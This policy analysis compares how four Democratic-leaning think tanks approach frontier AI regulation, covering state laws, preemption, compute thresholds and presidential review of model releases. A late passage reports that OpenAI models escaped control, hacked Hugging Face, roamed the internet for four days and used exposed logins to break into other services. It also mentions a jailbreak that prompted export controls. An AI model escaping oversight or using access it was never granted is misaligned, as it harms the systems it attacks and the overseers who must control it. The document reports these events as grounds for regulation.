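# How Democratic-aligned think tanks differ on regulating frontier AI

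## The four think tanks and the rules in dispute

Frontier AI regulation covers laws, proposed laws and executive actions aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the few companies that build them. Three US states have enacted such laws, but Congress has not. Four think tanks close to the Democratic Party advise its politicians on what Congress should do: the Center for American Progress (CAP), the Roosevelt Institute, Third Way and the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI). They cannot make law themselves, but congressional staff may draw on their reports, memos, agendas and press statements.

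The four think tanks give different advice. Their differences had few consequences in Congress over the past two years, when Republicans held both chambers, but Democrats take over both in January 2027.

### The institutes

The Roosevelt Institute, the oldest of the four, was formed in 1987, when two foundations devoted to the legacy of Franklin and Eleanor Roosevelt merged. It combines a think tank with a student network and a partnership with the Franklin D. Roosevelt presidential library. It is on the party's left, and its stated concern is that too few people hold too much economic and political power. Its think tank has five programmes, including Corporate Power, and Worker Power and Economic Security. None has AI or technology in its name, so the institute covers AI through other subjects. In 2024 it published a paper on antitrust analysis of emerging AI technologies and another on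 the risks of AI agents in financial services. In July 2026 it added two on data centers.

The Roosevelt Institute's most direct proposal about AI companies appeared in The Nation. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued that the government should hold shares in AI developers and use their voting rights. Elizabeth Wilkins is Roosevelt's president and CEO, and Todd Tucker directs its work on industrial policy and trade. The institute then led its weekly newsletter with the essay, under the headline *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* (2026).

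PPI belongs to the other wing. It was set up in 1989 by the Democratic Leadership Council, which centrist Democrats had formed after Ronald Reagan's landslide defeat of Walter Mondale in 1984. By its own account, PPI began as the "intellectual home of the New Democrats", the centrists around Bill Clinton, and became known as Clinton's "idea mill". Its main paper on AI law is Fung (2025), *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, a short policy brief that asks Congress to pause state AI regulation for three years. Andrew Fung, then a Senior Economic & Technology Policy Analyst, argues largely on economic grounds. Fung warns that conflicting state rules would raise companies' costs and slow American AI development, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add nearly $7 trillion to world output over ten years.

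The Center for American Progress (CAP) grew out of opposition to George W. Bush. John Podesta, Clinton's former chief of staff, founded it in 2003, and CAP traces the idea to the start of the Iraq War. It calls itself independent, nonpartisan and progressive. Annenberg Classroom's short reference entry, *Center for American Progress*, notes that many of its experts once worked for Democratic presidents or members of Congress and that, unlike many think tanks, it has a lobbying arm. Neera Tanden is its president.

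Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy, leads CAP's writing on AI, often with Megan Shahi, who was director of technology policy in 2023. In April 2023 Conner's *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* urged President Biden to issue an executive order on AI. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023) reported that an "influential progressive think tank" wanted enforceable rules. In August 2023 Shahi and Conner's *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* extended the request to the whole of government. CAP's later work includes *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a joint report with Governing for Impact on powers that federal agencies already hold, and a Center for American Progress (2025) report on proposals to block state AI laws. By the autumn of 2026 CAP staff outside the technology team were also writing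 about AI, covering collective bargaining and military use.

Third Way is the youngest of the four. Roll Call's *In Search of the Third Way* (2005) reported that the group meant to help pass bills as well as propose ideas. It had already surprised some Democrats by circulating letters in favour of a bill on class-action lawsuits that most of the party's allies left alone. Matt Bennett, one of the founders, said that PPI promoted centrist ideas through conferences and publications, while Third Way would "focus on legislative advocacy" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Third Way*). Third Way now describes itself as a national think tank and advocacy organization of the centre-left.

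Third Way is in an open quarrel with the party's left. Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026) reported in August that it had declared "war" on democratic socialists, and added that establishment Democrats had made little case for what they favour. The second criticism fits Third Way poorly on AI. In July 2025, on the day President Trump released the AI Action Plan, a deregulatory strategy, Third Way published its own agenda for Democratic leaders. Mike Sexton, its AI adviser, explained the purpose to Jones (2025), for *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, saying that many people thought Democrats in Congress had no good sense of what the party wanted on AI. Ruth Whittaker, the director of technology policy, followed in November with Third Way's *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025). In May 2026, Third Way published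 a roadmap on job losses, which QOSHE's *Third Way offers game plan for AI job disruption* (2026) summarized, and an explanatory memo, Sexton (2026), *What Are Frontier AI Models?*.

### The documents

The table lists the main publications. The rows for the Center for American Progress are the fullest, partly because it keeps a dated list of its own work.

| Institute | Date | Document | Subject |
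|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | April 2023 | Conner, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* | A presidential order on AI |
| CAP | 10 August 2023 | Shahi and Conner, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* | Federal strategy |
| CAP | 1 February 2024 | Shahi, Conner and colleagues, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone* | Duties of developers and of companies that build on their models |
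| CAP | 2024 | Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* | Agencies' existing powers |
| CAP | November 2025 | Center for American Progress, report on a moratorium | Blocking state AI laws |
| CAP | 6 August 2026 | Conner, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* | Presidential control of releases |
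| CAP | 10 September 2026 | Conner, Murphy and Fritz, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* | Talks with China |
| CAP | 22 September 2026 | Alvarez and Conner, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* | Waivers from federal rules |
| CAP | 21 October 2026 | Glass, *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* | Unions and AI |
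| Roosevelt | 27 June 2024 | *Promoting Innovation Ecosystems in Antitrust* | Competition in AI |
| Roosevelt | 26 September 2024 | *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* | AI in finance |
| Roosevelt | 21 July 2026 | *AI's Physical Footprint* and *Empowering the South or Draining It?* | Data centers |
| Roosevelt | 24 July 2026 | Wilkins and Tucker, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* | Public shareholding in AI companies |
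| Third Way | 23 July 2025 | AI agenda for Democratic leaders | Reply to Trump's AI Action Plan |
| Third Way | 21 November 2025 | Whittaker, *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* | Federal and state law |
| Third Way | May 2026 | Roadmap on AI and jobs | Job disruption |
| Third Way | 15 May 2026 | Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* | Definitions and federal standards |
| PPI | 4 April 2025 | Mandel, *The AI Investment Surge and Manufacturing* | Investment |
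| PPI | June 2025 | Fung, *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* | Pausing state AI laws |

These documents commit their institutes to different degrees. Fung states an institutional position, writing that "PPI supports a temporary pause". Whittaker's statement uses "we" and went out as a press release. CAP's articles carry a notice that the conclusions are those of American Progress. The Nation essay ran in an outside magazine under two bylines, but one belongs to Roosevelt's president, so it is hard to read as a private opinion. An institute's positions can also change when its staff changes.

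Gaps in what the think tanks have published need similar care. An institute with no AI programme may publish nothing on, say, how large a model must be before a law covers it, but that would reflect its staff and budget more than its convictions, so its silence is not opposition. Publication dates also matter. PPI's brief came out before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, and Fung could still write that no state had passed comprehensive AI regulation.

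### The terms

Conner describes frontier models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". As Conner says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this benchmark moves, so it is not always clear which models qualify. Conner sees OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with several others behind. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one from each of seven companies, including France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

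A statute needs something firmer, and legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, which covers every model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. Sexton also reports that about 239 models may have passed 10^26 by 2030.

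Under that projection, a law with a fixed threshold would end up covering many models no longer considered frontier. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that better algorithms can cut the compute an advanced model needs, so a fixed threshold could also miss a dangerous model. The institute recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look. Sexton would let officials change the threshold and add models based on their capabilities.

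The federal office best placed to make such judgments is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate models before release. CAISI depends on those agreements because no statute gives it authority over developers. A draft House bill from June 2026 would formally authorize it with $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The bill would also have CAISI license independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that check developers' safety claims.

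Preemption is when Congress overrides state law on a subject. How much it overrides depends on the form of preemption. Fung uses a failed 2022 privacy bill to explain two forms. A federal "floor" sets minimum protections that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" sets a national standard that they may not exceed. The bill would have set a ceiling, and Nancy Pelosi and Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it would weaken California's stricter law. It never reached a vote in the House. A moratorium temporarily bans state regulation, and it can take effect without a federal rule to replace the state rules. In May 2025, House Republicans passed one that would have lasted ten years.

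Throughout their work, the four institutes also distinguish, often without naming the distinction, between rules on how a company builds a model and rules on what people do with it. Suppose a nursing home uses an AI system to set staffing levels, an example Conner gave in 2023. A law on building might require the model's developer to test it for dangerous capabilities and publish a safety plan. A law on use would require the home to staff safely and treat residents fairly, and would apply even if the software were old and small. Sexton's example of a rule on use is the Take It Down Act, a federal law that punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent but does not regulate the underlying tool.

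AI agents, programs that let a model operate a computer by itself, don't fit neatly into either kind. Sexton notes that products such as OpenAI's Codex are not frontier models, so laws written for models will not cover them.

Because of this distinction, two proposals could both be called preemption but block different state laws. Whittaker wants Congress to replace state laws "regulating AI developers", which would leave state rules on use largely in place. Fung objects to the hundreds of state bills on the uses of AI, and the pause in the PPI brief would stop those too.

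### The law in December 2026

California's governor signed the first state frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), SB 315 will require outside audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank outside the four, shows that the laws all require developers to write and publish a safety plan, assess their models for severe risks and act to reduce those risks.

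No federal statute does any of this, and Trump has tried to remove the state laws. The Senate rejected the House moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to act against state AI laws without Congress, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override them, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). In June the administration, alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest models, set up a review of frontier models before release. The review is officially voluntary. Conner calls it de facto licensing, meaning that no statute requires companies to get government approval but they cannot safely go without it.

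The November elections changed who will write the next bill. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also count 30 Democratic governors, the party's first majority of governorships since 2011. Trump keeps the veto, and Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Even so, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal standard, making that standard a floor in Fung's terms. Obernolte has not signed on to the change.

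## Which harms each institute wants to prevent

Much of the disagreement over AI rules comes from different views of what could go wrong. People who worry about software wrongly turning down tenants will want rules on how AI is used, while those who worry about a model breaking into a hospital's computers will want rules on how companies build models. The remedies that the four institutes recommend to lawmakers therefore depend on each institute's view of the danger, which it seldom states.

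Most of the institutes' writing about AI harms concerns six of them: AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, job loss, discrimination and concentrated corporate power. Weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control are the usual examples of catastrophic risk because each could hurt very many people at once.

### CAP's early warning and its return

CAP raised catastrophic risk as early as 7 July 2023, two years before the main AI papers of Third Way and PPI. Shahi and Conner (2023) were replying for CAP to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public what a national AI strategy should contain. Most of their letter concerns civil rights, jobs and elections. But they also asked for laws to prevent and respond to "threats of catastrophic risk", and for the National Security Council to help assess the danger of "runaway artificial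 general intelligence", a broadly capable system that its operators no longer control.

Shahi and Conner proposed that Congress could require a technical kill switch in AI deployments, or let the president temporarily take a dangerous system out of interstate commerce. They gave TikTok as the reason to legislate early. The government had struggled to act against an app with a foreign owner, and they expected a harder fight over a dangerous system built by an American company.

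The same letter covered almost every other harm in the debate. For workers who lose their jobs to AI, Shahi and Conner proposed a job guarantee, better unemployment insurance and European-style limits on layoffs. They wanted Congress to address discrimination by turning parts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from the Biden White House, into law. They suggested a monopoly tax to weaken the largest technology companies' control of AI, and they worried about cyberattacks on election systems. They also wanted the government to approve the highest-risk AI applications before anyone deploys them, and they wanted "high-risk" to include not only national security but any area where an automated system can upend a person's livelihood. That approval would depend on how a customer uses a system, so it differs from the vetting of frontier models that Congress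 is now debating.

In August, the Center for American Progress (2023) clarified its priorities in a revised version for general readers, which named three chief aims for the strategy: a binding AI Bill of Rights, a national jobs plan, and action against discrimination. The revised version still included catastrophic risk, as the last item in a list of things that new laws should cover.

The harms that the Center for American Progress (CAP) describes in its November 2025 report on blocking state AI laws all come from people and companies using AI. They include police identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric traits, in real time and without a warrant, which New Hampshire and Oregon forbid. Others are "surveillance pricing", which bills in five states would curb, and political deepfakes shortly before an election, which Minnesota and Texas ban. CAP also worries about the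 industry's power, and argues that the largest companies want Congress to override state laws because state scrutiny threatens their dominance.

CAP mentions artificial general intelligence once, in an argument about timing. It notes that industry leaders predict AGI could arrive within the ten years for which House Republicans wanted to freeze state law, but it names no harm that AGI might do. This is a little odd, because California's SB 53, which imposes duties on severe risks, was already law and a new moratorium could have blocked it. CAP could have cited SB 53 as an example of what was at stake, but it credits California only in general terms, for its accountability laws.

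The Center for American Progress returned to catastrophic risk in August 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the government. In its article on de facto licensing, Conner adopts the three categories of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a chemical, biological or radiological attack. Malfunction covers systems that fail or behave unexpectedly, including advanced models that their developers can no longer control. Systemic risk comes from the wide use of AI and can arise even if every system works as intended and nobody means any harm. Conner's example is mass job displacement.

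The categories are useful because each calls for different measures. Limits on who may use a model can hinder misuse, but they don't prevent a malfunction on the developer's own computers. Testing and the power to stop a model can deal with some malfunctions. None of these measures helps workers who lose their jobs because a model works well.

Conner's own remedies mostly address misuse and malfunction. Conner wants Congress to write requirements for frontier models and thinks it may have to give the president a temporary power to restrict one, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision. This resembles the 2023 letter, in which Shahi and Conner suggested the RESTRICT Act, a bill that combined executive action with quick intervention by Congress and the courts, as a possible model. In 2026, Conner adds the danger that a president could abuse control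 over AI releases, and thinks Trump's record makes that likely enough to plan for.

Conner proposes no specific measure on job loss, and demands only that Congress address people's concerns and prohibit the most harmful uses of AI. Conner also does not mention discrimination or the market power of large companies by name, though both dominated the November report. Some of the difference arises because the two documents have different subjects. Concern about catastrophic risk at CAP predates 2026, since Conner had co-signed the 2023 letter and returned to the issue when events made it urgent.

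### Third Way's change of emphasis

Third Way's position changed more in less time. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, published in July 2025, Sexton described two opposing camps and sided with neither. The "doomers" think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Their best-known figure, Machine Intelligence Research Institute founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants to shut down the data centers that train advanced AI, including military ones, and has suggested airstrikes on rogue training sites. The "accelerationists", most prominently the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, believe that any delay in AI causes deaths.

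Sexton considered both camps fringe but agreed with the accelerationists that the technology will advance whatever one government does. Sexton argued that if the United States slowed down on principle, China would take its place, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. Sexton therefore called regulating AI to slow it "a fool's errand" and saw the greatest risk in failing to put AI to use for Americans.

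The agenda has three parts, which Sexton called advance, protect and implement. To advance AI, Congress would ease permits for power plants, open federal land to data centers, spend more on research and admit more foreign specialists. It would also reject licensing regimes, which Sexton expected to shield established companies from newcomers. To implement AI, governments would put AI tutors in public schools, buy robots for construction and sanitation, and speed up adoption of driverless cars.

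"Protect" already covered catastrophic risk. Sexton wrote that hostile states and terrorist groups might become able to cause catastrophic harm with AI, and that rogue AI was a security problem in itself. Sexton called Yudkowsky's arguments "logically rigorous" and disagreed with the doomers mainly over the remedy, preferring to strengthen defenses rather than stop developers, as Yudkowsky would. Sexton wanted Congress to reverse the Trump administration's job cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and to give CISA, the FBI and the standards agency NIST more money to counter rogue AI threats to critical infrastructure. Those agencies would also work with AI companies to keep models safe from foreign spies and to check that they are aligned with human interests. Bias and sexual deepfakes got short entries. Sexton proposed a "right to contest AI" in matters such as lending and wanted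 Congress to make sexual deepfakes a crime.

The balance had shifted by May 2026. Sexton wrote that the leading companies describe their work as a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capability, and that the speed of this transition was no longer an abstract question. This was largely because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build the next generation. Each round shortens the next and leaves lawmakers less time to act.

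Sexton's example is that AI wrote nearly all the code for Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Both are agent programs, not frontier models, so the example is better evidence of faster software development than of models designing better models. The worry about time still holds, though, because if developers release stronger models at shorter intervals for any reason, Congress has less time between them.

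Sexton also discusses the danger of autonomous weapons at length, in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Sexton argues that a military using superintelligent weapons without adequate safeguards could cause the catastrophes AI researchers fear most, but a democracy without such weapons might fall behind a less scrupulous enemy. Sexton does not resolve this dilemma, but calls for strict, enforceable safety rules and a path for responsible use in national security.

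The largest change concerns regulation. In 2025, Sexton wrote that protection should not rely mainly on constraining AI development. The 2026 memo calls regulating development, especially of the riskiest and most capable models, "an urgent policy priority". Then in August 2026, Third Way proposed mandatory review of frontier models before release, citing the risk of catastrophic and possibly irreversible harm. Such a review is hard to reconcile with the 2025 objection to licensing unless it spares smaller developers.

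Much else in Sexton's position stayed the same. In May 2026, Sexton still warned that punitive oversight would hand momentum to China, and still organized the argument around advancing, protecting and implementing. Both documents call for a single federal standard. In 2025 its purpose was to help developers comply with the law, and in 2026 it was also to keep safety risks from slipping through gaps between state laws. Sexton still prefers to punish people who misuse AI without restricting the tool, and still hopes to spread AI's benefits, but no longer ranks a failure to do so as the greatest risk.

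Sexton wrote both the 2025 agenda and the 2026 memo, so events are a better explanation for the shift than a change of author. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their newest models to selected organizations because of what those models could do in a cyberattack, and Sexton cites the restrictions.

### What PPI and Roosevelt have published

PPI has written the least about danger. In June 2025, Fung treated conflicting state laws as the main threat and gave harm from AI itself a few sentences. Fung expected copyright, "high-risk use cases, and other risks" to matter in the coming years, and thought that problems nobody had yet noticed would matter more. Fung therefore preferred a three-year pause on state laws to a ten-year one, since a decade without rules could let severe abuses arise with no recourse. Fung did not name those abuses or mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss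 of control.

Fung was writing ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos, which could explain the gap, but timing cannot explain it in the Progressive Policy Institute's (PPI) work from September 2026. In PPI's *Measuring AI’s Impact on Workers Requires a Better-Funded BLS* (2026), Beck Holtzman objects that "apocalyptic statements" by technology executives have spread alarm, but those statements are about the end of white-collar work. Holtzman considers the effect on jobs unsettled and wants Congress to spend about $60 million a year on better Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys to measure it. On the same day, PPI published a paper by Max Levin on robots and self-driving machinery. Levin wants a tax credit to speed up their adoption and safety standards for autonomous machines on job sites.

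*PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (O'Keefe, 2026) announced in August that Van Dyke, a former Google lawyer and Obama appointee, would work in the office of Representative Don Beyer of Virginia to help Congress build the expertise to "aid and regulate" AI. Van Dyke and PPI's chief executive both spoke of AI's benefits, and neither named a danger. A search of PPI's site found nothing on AI-assisted weapons, AI cyberattacks or loss of control. However, a paper on a subject as narrow as labor statistics or construction robots could leave out catastrophic risk without implying a view of it.

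A search of the Roosevelt Institute site for catastrophic or existential AI risk also found nothing, and none of its AI papers have titles that suggest they cover weapons or rogue models. The papers may still discuss these risks, so the most one can say is that Roosevelt has not made them a theme.

Roosevelt's 2024 work on finance comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In its newsletter, Roosevelt presented the paper on AI agents as a warning about risks to the whole financial system. A financial crisis can ruin millions of people without any weapon or escaped model. It would count as a systemic risk under the three categories Conner uses, though the usual list of catastrophic risks leaves it out.

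Throughout the rest of its work, Roosevelt worries about who makes the decisions about AI. Wilkins and Tucker's plan for public shareholding addresses that worry and could in principle help prevent other harms. A government with enough shareholder votes could press a developer to delay a dangerous model or to protect jobs. Whether it did would depend on who held office, which is the problem Conner sees with presidential control over releases.

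### The harms side by side

The table compares the documents that cover AI in general or several harms, plus PPI's September 2026 paper on jobs. Roosevelt has no row because no general Roosevelt paper on AI's harms turned up.

| Date | Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Job loss | Discrimination | Corporate power | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CAP, Shahi and Conner | Military AI | On elections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kill switches, binding AI Bill of Rights, job guarantee |
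| June 2025 | PPI, Fung | No | No | No | No | No | No | Three-year pause on state laws |
| July 2025 | Third Way, Sexton | Terrorist use of AI | On infrastructure | Yes | Retraining only | Yes | Only as a reason against licensing | Stronger security agencies |
| November 2025 | Center for American Progress | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Federal floor that states may exceed |
| May 2026 | Third Way, Sexton | Autonomous weapons | Yes | Implied | Economic disruption in general | Yes | No | Federal safety framework based on capabilities |
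| August 2026 | Center for American Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rules for frontier models, limited power to restrict one |
| September 2026 | Progressive Policy Institute | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Better labor statistics |

A "no" applies only to the document, not to the institute's work as a whole. Third Way, for instance, covered job loss in a separate roadmap in May 2026. Even so, the institutes further left are not consistently more cautious. Third Way wrote about rogue AI four months before CAP published a report that left it out, and Roosevelt, well to Third Way's left, has put less emphasis on catastrophic risk than Third Way has.

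### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

In the documents above, none of the four institutes argues, as many people on the left do, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, comes close. It objects that both "speculative doomsday predictions" and visions of an AI utopia treat AI's advance as unstoppable and society as a passive witness to it. AI Now wants people to treat AI as a fight about power, and people who think the outcome is fixed have little reason to organize against an employer or agency that uses AI badly.

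Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that AI carries both immediate and long-term risks, but argue that extreme positions on matters such as superintelligence rest on weak analysis and get in the way of effective governance.

Industry groups have used a similar argument to oppose AI safety legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition of technology companies, asked Governor Newsom to veto it, which he did. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Chamber of Progress argued that lawmakers should go after "real-life bad actors and harms" and not hold back the state's leading industry over "a theoretical scenario". AI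 Now also considers catastrophe speculative but wants to rein in the companies, so this shared view does not settle how strict the rules should be.

The argument is that catastrophic risk is speculative and that attention to it crowds out other harms. Events in 2026 have weakened the first claim. On 6 August the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) on his congressional website. It reports that OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for open-source AI, roamed the internet unchecked for four days and targeted a customer of another AI company. Along the way they used exposed logins to get into at least four services. A person who did this would have committed a felony. Conner's August article for CAP also cites the recent hacking by rogue models as a reason for Congress to act.

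These break-ins are both present harms and small cases of lost control. They prove that models can escape control and attack real systems, but they don't show how bad a future case could be. The damage fell far short of the mass harm that "catastrophic" implies.

Biology offers weaker support than the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack has happened and the biological harm is still a forecast. An opinion writer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described how scientists had used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses that kill strains of E. coli. Viruses of this type infect bacteria, and the research may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The writer fears that stronger models, automated laboratories and commercial DNA synthesis could let one malicious person do what once took the resources of a state.

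The institutes' publications give little support to the claim that attention to frontier risks crowds out attention to other harms. CAP's August 2026 article does not discuss discrimination, but CAP staff published on deregulation in September and on collective bargaining in October. Sexton devoted a section of the May 2026 memo to harms that frontier rules would miss, including discrimination and scams. However, think tanks can publish another paper more easily than Congress can pass another law. The distraction argument is most persuasive if Congress passes only one AI law, and that law combines safety duties for frontier developers with a ban on state AI rules. People could then lose existing protections against biased software in exchange for protection against rogue models.

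Public opinion gives politicians another reason to address present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI, notes that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily picture themselves in such a scenario. Concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. In August 2026, as local anger at AI increasingly focused on data centers, Conner similarly argued that rules for frontier models would not restore the public's trust unless Congress also dealt with job loss and the most harmful uses of AI.

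## Presidential control over model releases

Without a statute, the only federal controls on frontier models have come from presidents. Joe Biden made developers report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump's administration went much further in June 2026, when it forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold back a third. CAP, which had pressed Biden to act, warned in August 2026 that Trump had taken too much power.

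### What CAP asked of Biden

In the spring of 2023, scores of technology leaders called for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI systems. Conner rejected the idea in the April paper for the Center for American Progress, arguing that competition made a pause unlikely and that a pause without a plan would not help. Conner instead wanted an executive order that would require federal agencies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights when they used AI, and federal contractors to assess the risks of their AI tools. The order would also have the National Security Council and the White House science office list the president's existing powers to stop an American AI system that threatened the public, and advise whether the president needed new legal powers.

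Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it instructed federal agencies, but it also put duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defense. As Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress explain, developers of large general-purpose models with possible military uses had to report to the Commerce Department on how they trained them and on what happened when testers tried to make them misbehave. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

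While Biden's order was in force, the Center for American Progress (CAP) wanted the administration to go beyond it. Its June 2024 report with Governing for Impact, a group that works on federal regulation, found more than 80 ways to use existing laws "in lieu of congressional action", according to CAP's press release, *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*. The report's chapter on the White House argued that the president could use the Defense Production Act to demand information about models already on the market, and to ask for more than Biden had.

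In the chapter's boldest suggestion, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress proposed that the White House explore using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against dangerous American AI models. The law lets a president who has declared a national emergency block international transactions, but the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", which seems to rule out an American company's model. The two groups suggested that a model might qualify if its developer trained or ran it on foreign-made chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so on that reading a president could use emergency powers against nearly any American frontier model.

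The report presented these ideas as options for discussion that needed more vetting before anyone acted on them. It also proposed that the National Security Council write down in advance what kinds of threat would justify emergency action, that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel publish an opinion on which responses were legal, and that the administration share its plans with Congress and the public where possible. Biden left office before facing an emergency of this kind.

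### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the government. Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which set up a voluntary review for developers. Officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government can examine it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A group led by the National Security Agency had until 1 August to write the details, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Because the review concerns cyberattacks, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might escape it.

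The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But developers who take part have little protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order sets no deadline for officials to respond and no defined standard for deciding which models count. The firm also noted that the record is classified, so a developer would struggle to challenge a decision.

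Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including the company's own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came from the Commerce Department. The order applied within the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

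Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) adds that another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety testing. The Wall Street Journal report that Sexton cites identifies that company as Amazon.

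Next, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and told the government who they were, although it had planned an open launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was starting small at the government's request, and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

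By then Anthropic's models were available again. The government let the company restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described relations between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

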